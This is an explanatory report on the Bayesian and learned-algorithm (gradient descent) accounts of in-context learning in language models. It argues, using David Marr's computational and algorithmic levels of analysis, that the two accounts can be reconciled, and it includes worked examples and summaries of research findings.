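# Computational and Algorithmic Levels of Analysis as a Way to Reconcile Accounts of In-Context Learning

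## What are the Bayesian and the learned-algorithm accounts of in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user gives the model a few solved cases and one unsolved case, and the model completes the unsolved one in the same way. Researchers have mostly explained this ability in two ways. On the Bayesian account, the model's predictions are those that probability theory prescribes when the task is uncertain and each example helps narrow down what it is. On the learned-algorithm account, the network carries out a learning procedure, such as gradient descent, as it processes the examples. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) also names these as the main theoretical perspectives. A further proposal, which borrows a distinction from cognitive science, is that the two accounts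 answer different questions and can both be true.

### A prompt and the network that completes it

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) illustrate in-context learning with a three-line prompt in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The first line reads "Albert Einstein was German", the second reads "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the third stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to give a nationality. The third line alone could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", and only the first two lines make a nationality the likely next word.

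In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 and tested it on more than two dozen datasets. They gave the model no examples, one example, or as many as its input could hold, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models often gained more from examples.

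A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-3 and most of its successors are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. A transformer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the vectors. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a large body of text better, and afterwards they stay fixed. The *activations* are the vectors themselves, which the network computes afresh for every input. Because the weights stay fixed after training, whatever the model picks up from the examples in a prompt must be in the activations.

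Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position it may draw on, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A large dot product means a good match. The softmax function converts these dot products into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. A small feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately.

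### The Bayesian account

A *task*, in this account, is a process that could have produced the text, such as "write a name, then that person's nationality". It fixes how probable each continuation is. The *task prior* is the probability of each possible task before any example has appeared. Each example then shifts probability towards the tasks that made it likely, in accordance with Bayes' rule:

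p(task | context) is proportional to p(context | task) × p(task)

The result is the *posterior*. To predict the next token, one need not settle on a single task. One takes the prediction that each task would make and averages them, with each task counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(next | context) = sum over tasks of p(next | task, context) × p(task | context)

This average is the *posterior predictive*, and the Bayesian account is the claim that in-context learning is, exactly or approximately, prediction by it.

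An example with invented numbers shows how it produces learning. Suppose that only two tasks are possible after a name, giving the nationality (prior 0.2) and giving the occupation (prior 0.8), and that the correct nationality comes next with probability 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. With no examples, the probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The Einstein line raises the probability of the nationality task from 0.2 to about 0.69, which raises the probability of "Polish" to 0.65. The Gandhi line raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.86. Performance improves with each example, though the formula and the prior stay the same.

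Xie and colleagues first set out this account. They imagined that pretraining text (the text a model first learns to predict) comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emits a token from each. To generate a document, one draws a "concept" (their word for what this report calls a task), which sets the transition probabilities for the whole document. A biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. Predicting later sentences well requires using the earlier ones as evidence about the document's concept.

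They then assumed that the language model fits the pretraining distribution perfectly, so its response to a prompt is by definition the posterior predictive, and the argument needs no separate inference procedure. They still had to prove that this prediction is a good one, which isn't obvious because prompts differ from pretraining text. A biography, for example, hardly ever jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such transition between examples is improbable under the pretraining distribution and could mislead the inference about which concept the examples share.

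The proof compares each wrong concept with the one that generated the examples. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between the prompt's probability under the wrong concept and its probability under the right one, divided by the number of examples, n. The wrong concept's weight in the model's average over concepts is proportional to exp(n × r), so if r settles at a negative number, that weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. The value of r depends partly on the evidence against the wrong concept from the tokens inside each example, which Xie and colleagues measure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It also depends on the junctions between examples, which contribute an error of bounded size. When the evidence exceeds the error for every wrong concept, a condition they call distinguishability, the model's top prediction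 converges on the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding junctions. Concepts too alike to tell apart make nearly the same predictions, so even then the excess error shrinks, under further conditions, roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be in the pretraining mixture. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor and a particular family of artificial text.

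To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic dataset with 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens and five concepts. They trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of the examples. Extra examples did not help when a transformer was pretrained on only one concept. They also did not help when the transitions between tokens in the pretraining data were random, even though that data included every possible pair of tokens. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts outside the pretraining mixture.

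One result fits the theory poorly. In one version of the dataset, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out pretraining text about equally well (losses of 1.33 and 1.35), but with 64 examples in the prompt the transformer reached 81% accuracy and the LSTM 96%. Two perfect predictors would show no such gap. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may resemble hidden Markov models more closely, and they leave the effect of architecture open.

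### The learned-algorithm account

The other account starts from a different toy problem, linear regression. The prompt consists of pairs (x_i, y_i), where each x_i is a vector and each y_i a number, followed by a new vector x_query whose number is missing. A linear model predicts w · x for some vector of coefficients w, and learning means finding a good w. The usual measure of how bad a given w is, the loss, is half the sum of its squared errors:

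L(w) = ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, here Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i, and each step moves w a short way in the opposite direction. The length of the move depends on a chosen number, the step size η. If w starts at zero, every initial prediction is zero and the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i. One step therefore gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for the new vector is

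η Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

An attention layer without the softmax is called *linear attention*. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i and the query is x_query, the output is Σ y_i (x_i · x_query). This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent, up to the factor η, which the layer's weights can supply.

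Take the examples x_1 = (1, 0) with y_1 = 2 and x_2 = (0, 1) with y_2 = −1, the query (1, 1), and a step size of 0.5. Gradient descent moves w from zero to (1, −0.5) and predicts 0.5. Linear attention finds that the query matches each key with a dot product of 1, adds the values to get 1, and multiplies by 0.5. The answers agree, although the attention layer never forms w at all. (The rule that fits both examples exactly, w = (2, −1), predicts 1, so a single step has gone only halfway.)

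Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, extended this correspondence to trained networks. In their construction, the layer also subtracts from each y_i the part that the updated model already predicts. The next layer then works on the remaining errors, so a stack of layers performs a series of gradient steps. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, and experiments give strong evidence that training finds them for a single linear layer. They trained one on regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions, drawing a new rule for every problem, and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The losses were identical and the predictions were nearly identical. After a simple rescaling, the learned weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets produced a layer that worked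 as well as either. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, later proved that with normally distributed inputs and coefficients, the single linear layer with the lowest training loss implements one step of gradient descent.

Trained networks with multiple linear attention layers did better than plain gradient descent run for one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. Trained networks with softmax matched the researchers' construction less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues described their findings as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and gradient descent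 as perhaps one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning. Akyürek and colleagues pursued the same hypothesis in parallel, with a more elaborate construction.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language. They pointed out that attention to the examples in a prompt, without softmax, has the same algebraic form as adding an update to a weight matrix. They then compared in-context learning with retraining on the same examples, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets. In-context learning also corrected 86% of the cases that retraining corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. These percentages leave out cases that only in-context learning corrected. On one sentiment dataset, retraining raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning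 raised it to 92.7%, so most of the improvement from in-context learning there has no counterpart in the retrained model.

A more recent version drops the restriction to linear attention. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that one can delete a stretch of context from a transformer's input, make a compensating change to the weights of a feed-forward network, and get exactly the same output. They also write the token-by-token weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but call these updates implicit because the hardware never computes them. The equivalence holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights. As they note, any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. They recover a step on the ordinary squared error only in a special case with linear attention and hand-picked weights.

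The statement that a transformer "does gradient descent" can mean either that the network gives the same output as gradient descent for every input, whatever steps it takes, or that it actually carries out the steps of gradient descent. The learned-algorithm account makes the second, stronger claim, which is why von Oswald and colleagues inspected the weights as well as comparing predictions.

### Why the accounts look like rivals

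Brown and colleagues had already noticed that their results left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task "from scratch" when it processes a prompt or recognises a task it learned in training. They thought the answer could vary by task, with translation surely learned in training and word unscrambling more likely learned from the prompt. The two accounts seem to give opposite answers. In the work of Xie and colleagues, the examples select one of the concepts learned in pretraining, and the network fails on new concepts. In the work of von Oswald and colleagues, the network fits a function whose coefficients it has never encountered.

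However, that contrast comes largely from the choice of examples. Recognising an old task and learning a new one can both be Bayesian, given different priors. A task prior can cover infinitely many tasks, such as every possible vector of regression coefficients, and then the posterior predictive will fit new functions too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show both behaviours in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains in the set, the network learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence, and it failed on other chains. With many, it estimated the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked on chains outside the set. With an intermediate number, it generalised at first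 and later switched to identification. Gibson and colleagues compared the network with a Bayesian predictor in each case. The predictor for identification assumes knowledge of the particular chains in the training set, while the predictor for generalisation assumes only the broader distribution from which they came. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes the same distinction between memorising and generalising predictors, and relates it to the older contrast between retrieving a task and learning one.

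A second conflict is harder to remove. The posterior predictive averages over tasks, and its formula contains no loss, step size or starting value for w. Gradient descent has all three, but it has no prior and doesn't average over tasks. If both accounts describe the mechanism inside the network, they describe different mechanisms, and evidence for one should count against the other.

On the *levels view*, the Bayesian account says what in-context learning computes and the learned-algorithm account says how, so only the second describes machinery. The view relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level (the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it), the algorithmic level (the representations and steps that produce the solution) and the implementation level (their physical realisation). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis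 for Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to language models and place Bayesian models at the computational level, where they can be useful even if a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes a confusion of levels in the study of people, which is to assume that something in the head is applying Bayes' rule because behaviour is consistent with Bayesian inference. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) had earlier offered a hypothesis that fits Marr's scheme, namely that transformers appear to do gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference within their capacity. On the levels view, a network could run gradient descent in every layer and still be Bayesian at the computational level, provided that its predictions come close enough to the posterior predictive.

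## What did David Marr mean by the computational and algorithmic levels?

The levels view takes its terms from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), and its strength depends on how one reads them. Marr wrote the book partly in reaction to two habits of the time. Researchers in artificial intelligence tended to treat a program that performed a task as a theory of that task, while neuroscientists concentrated on the properties of single cells. Marr thought both groups had skipped the step of working out what problem vision solves.

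### The cash register

The book explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. The cash register does addition, which turns a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, into a single number, 7. Addition has the same properties whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and whatever the procedure for adding them.

Marr also explains why a cash register should add prices rather than, say, multiply them. He starts from rules that customers expect a bill to obey. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring its cost back to zero. Marr takes these rules to single out addition. A computational theory in his sense therefore consists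 of a function and an argument that the function suits the problem.

The *algorithmic level* covers how the machine gets from the prices to the total. Cash registers usually represent the amounts in decimal digits. They add the rightmost column first and carry when a column's sum exceeds 9. The *implementation level* covers the physical machinery that carries out these steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register, but with a brain and a pencil instead of wires and transistors.

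### One function, many algorithms

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The problem and the hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but they leave many possibilities open. For example, someone adding 37 and 25 by the column method adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2, carries the 1 and adds the tens to get 62. Someone else could start at 37 and count up 25 times. A Roman clerk could pool the symbols of XXXVII and XXV, then swap five Xs for an L and two Vs for an X to get LXII. Apart from the notation, all three procedures have the same input-output function, so no list of sums and answers, however long, can show which one someone used.

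Timing and mistakes can show which algorithm a person uses to add. Counting up takes longer when the second number is larger, while the column method takes longer only when there are more digits. Someone who loses count will typically be off by one or two, while someone who forgets to carry from the ones column will get an answer that is ten too low. Marr relied on this kind of evidence in his own work on stereo vision, the use of small differences between the two eyes' images to judge depth. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed one algorithm for it in 1976 and another in 1979, without changing their account of the problem to be solved. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first algorithm, and gave the best evidence that it uses something like the second.

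Writers on the subject don't always separate computing a function from approximating it. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways to choose the option with the highest expected value. One can calculate every expected value, pick the option that pays best in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. Only the first method always finds the right option. Suppose one bet pays $10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and another pays $8 for certain. The risky bet is worth only $6 on average, but a person who looks only at the most likely outcome will prefer it. The entry treats it as an open question whether an algorithm must compute the function exactly or may only approximate it when time and memory are limited.

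### Why Marr started with the problem

Marr thought that research should start with the problem being solved, even though algorithms and mechanisms are easier to observe, because an algorithm is easier to understand when one knows what it is for. He compared this to bird flight, which nobody could understand by studying only feathers. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense once one knows some aerodynamics. Similarly, the wiring of the retina can explain how its cells respond to light, but explaining why each cell responds to a circular patch of the image also requires the mathematics of filtering images.

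Marr also used the levels to dismiss objections that he thought confused one level with another. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had criticised Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar because a computer could not run it in reverse to analyse a sentence. Marr thought this missed the point because Chomsky's theory specified the correct analysis of a sentence and left open how anyone arrives at it.

Starting with the problem is harder when nobody built the system for a known purpose. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe how this approach worked for a brain circuit that helps to control eye movements. Recordings showed that the circuit receives signals about the eye's velocity and sends signals about its position. Position is the integral of velocity over time, so researchers quickly inferred that the circuit computes an integral.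 But such clues are often missing, and Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about finding them. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, add that Marr could not have foreseen how much brain imaging and artificial neural networks would help researchers who start from the mechanism. These objections are to Marr's advice about the order of research, and one can reject that advice while still distinguishing what a system computes from how it computes it.

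### Three readings of "computational level"

Shagrir and Bechtel point out in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that Marr never gave a systematic account of the computational level, and that philosophers have interpreted it in radically different ways. Three interpretations matter for in-context learning.

On one reading, the computational level describes *the input-output function that a system in fact computes*. Egan defends a version of this reading in *How to Think about Mental Content*. Her main example is a filter from Marr's theory of early vision that smooths the image on the retina and measures how brightness changes across it. The mathematical description of the filter does not mention vision. The same device would compute the same function in an ear, or on a planet where light behaves differently, although there it might not help an animal see. Egan agrees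 that a theory of vision must add facts about the normal environment to explain why the filter is useful, but she keeps those facts out of the description of what the filter computes.

It is not always obvious which function that is. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, discusses an electrical gate that one can interpret in two ways. Suppose that its output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir concludes that facts outside the gate, such as what its inputs represent, help to settle what it computes. (The problem is less pressing for a language model, since its developers decide which outputs are the probabilities of which tokens.)

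On a second reading, the computational level is *the problem together with its ideal solution*. Bayesian cognitive scientists usually use the term this way. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2014) give this definition in *Rational use of cognitive resources* and add that both the problem and the solution can be stated in pure mathematics, without assuming that any system could carry the solution out. Bechtel and Shagrir think this differs from what Marr meant. In their view, he wanted to characterise, in idealised form, the function that the visual system actually computes, whereas Bayesians characterise the function that it *should* compute and assume that it comes close to doing so.

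Shagrir and Bechtel favour a third reading, *the function plus its fit to the environment*. They illustrate it with the first step in stereo vision, which is to match each point in the left eye's image with the corresponding point in the right eye's image. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio's solution requires that each dot have at most one match and that the shift between matched dots vary smoothly across almost all of the image. These conditions lead to correct matches because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, a brain could compute the same function and get the matches wrong. The function need not be the best possible one, and Shagrir and Bechtel explicitly include rules of thumb that work because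 they exploit some real regularity.

An experiment that Zednik and Jäkel describe shows how the readings differ. People see bars of different lengths and sort them into two categories, A and B, trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Half the bars are in each category. The A bars average 10 cm and the B bars 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. By Bayes' rule, an 11 cm bar is equally likely to be either, so the ideal policy is to answer "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it. Because the categories overlap, even this policy gets about 16% of the bars wrong.

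If a machine switches from "A" to "B" at 10 cm, then on the first reading its complete and correct computational-level description is that it answers "B" to anything longer than 10 cm and "A" to the rest. On the second reading, the computational-level account of the problem is still the 11 cm rule, which the machine does not follow, and the machine's error rate is about 26%. On the third reading, the account would explain that the machine does as well as it does because longer bars really are more likely to be B. The 10 cm rule would be ideal in a different environment, where about 88% of the bars came from category B. A researcher who is free to choose the prior can therefore make many kinds of behaviour look optimal, which is one source of the dispute over whether Bayesian models of the mind are testable.

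The statement that in-context learning computes the posterior predictive is similarly ambiguous. It can be read as a claim about a network's outputs, which measurements could refute, or as a claim about the problem of predicting from examples, which could be true even if the network predicts badly. The levels view draws on both readings, because it treats the posterior predictive as the ideal solution to the problem and also claims that the network's outputs come close to it.

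### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a research method. He had spent about 15 years developing cognitive architectures, which are general theories of the mechanisms behind thought. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, he credits Marr with persuading him that many findings in psychology reflect the world people live in more than the mechanisms of their minds. Anderson started from a "principle of rationality", which holds that the mind always works to make behaviour as well adapted as possible. He treated this principle as a hypothesis to be judged by its predictions, and did not derive it from evolution, which often fails to optimise.

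The method, *rational analysis*, has six steps:

1. State exactly what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and try again.

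Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), applied the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. Memory shows how it works. The goal is to retrieve the memories that one needs now without wasting effort on the others. Let p be the probability that a particular memory is needed. The best policy is to consider memories in order, from the highest p to the lowest, and to stop when

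p × (cost of missing a needed memory) < (1 − p) × (cost of retrieving a useless one)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a useless retrieval, for example, the search should end when p falls below 0.1.

Anderson used Bayes' rule to estimate p. The odds that a memory is needed are the odds based on its past use, multiplied by a factor for each cue in the present situation. That factor is the probability of seeing the cue if the memory is needed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the memory is not needed. To model the effect of past use, he borrowed a model of library loans in which some books are more popular than others and demand for each fades with time. From this he derived a good approximation to the rate at which people forget, as well as the power law of practice, which describes how performance improves with repetition.

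Soar, a rival architecture, already explained the power law mechanistically, by proposing that the mind merges several mental steps into a single "chunk". Anderson accepted that chunking might well occur, but he argued that the real explanation lay in the pattern of the world's demands on memory, and that chunking might be one way the mind adapts to that pattern. Similarly, on the levels view, the statistics of the training text explain a model's predictions, and gradient descent is a possible means of reaching them.

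Anderson's model of the environment needed separate evidence because library loans are only an analogy for memory. According to the entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he and Lael Schooler later found similar statistics in the recurrence of words in *New York Times* headlines. Researchers have since used larger datasets from Twitter and Reddit to revise the model and make more precise predictions.

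Bayes' rule became the usual ideal for learning because learning from examples means drawing conclusions that the examples do not guarantee. Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, calls the rule an optimal solution to such inductive problems. In the experiment with the bars, "optimal" means making the fewest expected errors. For a bar of any given length, the chance that an answer is wrong equals the posterior probability of the other category, so choosing the more probable category gives the fewest expected errors at every length, and therefore overall. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the same argument works with each chance of error weighted by how bad that error is.

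The guarantee holds only if the prior and the other assumed probabilities match the environment. In a laboratory the experimenter can set them, but in natural settings the researcher has to estimate or guess them. Anderson assumed in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) that people start with a weak prior model of the world and use experience to develop stronger models of particular parts of it. Bayes' rule is also popular for a more practical reason. Zednik and Jäkel note that few of the other ways to formalise reasoning under uncertainty are as well developed or as widely known as probability theory.

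### Are there really three separate levels?

Marr did not always count three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four, with an extra level at which one commits an algorithm to particular mechanisms before considering the hardware. Marr's *Representing visual information* describes only two. Griffiths and colleagues propose a series of levels between the computational and the algorithmic. They object to the third step of Anderson's method because they think computational limits don't belong in a description of the ideal solution. They prefer to state the ideal first, then add assumptions about which operations a mind can perform and what resources each requires, asking at every stage how the mind could best use those operations. The number of levels therefore seems to be a matter of convenience. Reconciling the two accounts of in-context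 learning requires only the distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it.

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver challenged that distinction in 2011. They argued that computational and algorithmic descriptions are both sketches of a mechanism that leave out some of its structure. A full explanation would fill in the missing structure, and what researchers learn about the mechanism's parts limits what they can say about its function. If so, a theory of what a system computes is an incomplete theory of how it works, and the two don't answer independent questions.

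Shagrir and Bechtel agree that the levels constrain each other, since specifying a function rules out every algorithm that does not compute it. But they deny that the computational level is just a less detailed picture of the machinery. Someone working at the algorithmic level studies the inside of the system, while someone working at the computational level studies its environment. In stereo vision, for example, matching dots smoothly gives the right answer because most surfaces are smooth. No amount of detail about neurons would explain why the method works.

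This reply works for the why, but it is weaker for the input-output function. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* describes that function as an abstract characterisation of how a physical mechanism's initial states cause its end states. Facts about the mechanism can therefore correct a mistaken claim about the function. Suppose a cash register has room for only six digits, including cents. Every ordinary shopping bill would support the conclusion that it computes addition, but inspecting the mechanism would show that it cannot give the correct total for a bill of $10,000.

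## Why would a network trained only to predict be Bayesian at the computational level?

Pretraining only penalises the network for each token it predicts badly, but a short argument shows that the predictor with the lowest expected penalty is the Bayesian posterior predictive. Ortega, Wang and colleagues set out this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a year before GPT-3 appeared, for any network that carries information forward as it processes a sequence. Genewein, Li and colleagues use it in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) to work out what prompts can and can't do.

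### From prediction error to the posterior predictive

The argument assumes that training data are generated in two steps. First, a task τ is drawn from the task prior P(τ). The task then generates a sequence of tokens x with probability P(x | τ). The network receives only the sequence. At each position, its *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and three bits if it was 1/8. The losses add up to −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the network gives to the whole sequence.

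Because the network never sees the task, its expected loss depends only on how often each sequence turns up across all tasks. That frequency is the *Bayesian mixture*:

ξ(x) = sum over tasks of P(τ) × P(x | τ)

The next step compares the network's expected loss with the loss of a predictor that uses ξ itself:

E[−log π(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x) / π(x)) = KL(ξ || π)

The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mixture ξ and the network's distribution. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two agree on every sequence that can occur. A predictor that isn't given the task therefore cannot beat ξ on average, and any that ties with ξ makes the same predictions.

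Predicting the true probability minimizes the average value of this penalty. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the average penalty per toss is 0.88 bits for predicting 0.7, 1 bit for predicting 0.5, and 1.10 bits for predicting 0.9.

The probability that the mixture ξ gives the nth token, given the tokens before it, is its probability for the first n tokens divided by its probability for the first n − 1. This ratio is the posterior predictive.

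Ortega and colleagues also explain the result in terms of the data. Tasks that make a given context likely produce more of the training sequences that begin with it, and each task's share of those sequences is equal to its posterior probability. The next tokens in the data therefore already follow the posterior predictive distribution, and a network can learn their frequencies without applying Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes a trained network as approximating the input-output map that Bayes' rule would define, without running the rule over an explicit prior.

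The mixture also learns quickly. Since ξ(x) is a sum, it is at least as large as the term P(τ) × P(x | τ) for the task that produced the sequence. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor that knows the task by at most log(1/P(τ)). In the earlier example, the nationality task had a prior of 0.2, so not knowing the task adds at most 2.3 bits to the total loss, however many names follow. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the same bound as an average per example, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

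### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose that each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the posterior predictive gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior mean is 8/12, or 0.667, while the raw frequency is 0.7. The most probable bias is still 0.7, but more of the posterior lies below that value than above it, which pulls the mean down.

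The training data show the same thing. Of all the sequences with seven heads in the first ten tosses, two thirds continue with heads. A network that predicted the raw frequency, 0.7, would add only about 0.004 bits to its average loss here, but raw frequencies do much worse early on. After two heads in two tosses, the raw frequency of heads is 1, while the Bayesian prediction is 0.75. A quarter of such sequences continue with tails, and a network that predicted the raw frequency would have an infinite loss on each of them.

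The answer changes with the prior, even if the tosses are the same. If half the training coins have a bias of 0.2 and half a bias of 0.8, seven heads in ten tosses make the second kind 256 times as probable as the first, and the posterior predictive is 0.798. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a two-layer transformer on these two kinds of coin and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They tested both on the same sequences, from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits. The transformers had the same design, so the difference between them came from the prior in their training data.

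Matching next-token predictions doesn't fully establish which prior and posterior a network has learned. Before the first toss, a predictor with a uniform prior and one that treats every coin as fair both give heads a probability of 0.5. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore had a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases generate many long sequences, and they recorded the share of heads in each. With an empty prompt, the shares were spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1, like the prior. With a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, they closely followed the exact posterior. This test is stricter than comparing single predictions, but it still uses only the network's outputs.

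Ortega and colleagues examined the memory states of a small LSTM that they had trained on sequences of ten coin tosses. The states formed a grid, with one direction for the number of heads and the other for the number of tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads led to nearly the same state. An ideal predictor needs only these two counts. They add that training runs with different starting weights can produce different sets of states, including some that are larger than necessary. Because the loss depends only on the predictions, the derivation shows which function a perfectly trained network computes, but not how it computes it.

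### What the argument assumes

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss. Genewein and colleagues say a network should come close to this predictor when it has enough capacity, training has fully converged, and the inputs resemble the training data.

*Capacity.* Feder and Urbanke built sequences from 16 symbols, each of which stood for a pair of hidden values. The two values changed independently, and the code that matched symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. An ideal predictor infers from the sequence which symbols belong together. After 1,024 symbols, it loses 0.038 bits per prediction more than a predictor that is given the exact source. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly more than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Judged by loss alone, these small networks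 looked like Bayesian predictors with too crude a model of the source. Eight-layer transformers, which also had more training, lost 0.040 bits, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from training.

*Convergence.* The derivation identifies the best predictor, but it does not show that gradient descent will reach it. The expected loss counts each context in proportion to how often it occurs, so a network can be badly wrong about a very rare context while barely increasing its loss. Zhang and colleagues bound the average error of a pretrained transformer by the sum of two terms. One reflects the limits of the architecture and shrinks as the network gets deeper, and the other shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Their bound applies to the weights that minimise the loss on the training text, so it accounts for limited data but not for training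 that fails to find those weights.

The loss constrains the network's predictions only after contexts that occur in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model pretrained on text without numbers or mathematical symbols can hardly be expected to work out 2 × 3 from a prompt. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about sequences longer than any in training.

When each token is familiar but the source is not, the Bayesian prediction still exists but may be poor. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of independent values under a fixed code, then scrambled the symbols in the test sequences. This destroyed the independence that the training data had always shown. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor for the training data still had an excess loss of 2.299 bits per prediction relative to a predictor given the scrambled source's distribution.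 A transformer's excess loss was almost the same, at 2.309 bits.

Ordinary text raises a further difficulty, because nobody picks a task before writing it. Genewein and colleagues describe large language models as *implicitly* trained on samples from an unknown and complex mixture of sources. The predictor with the lowest loss on such text still gives every token its true conditional probability, but this is true of any distribution over sequences, even one that contains nothing we would call a task. To say that a model infers the task from a prompt, we must also assume that text comes from sources that keep some of their properties over a stretch of text and recur in similar form elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence with Bayesian prediction to fail where pretraining data do not come from a stable family of this kind.

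### What a prompt can do to a Bayesian predictor

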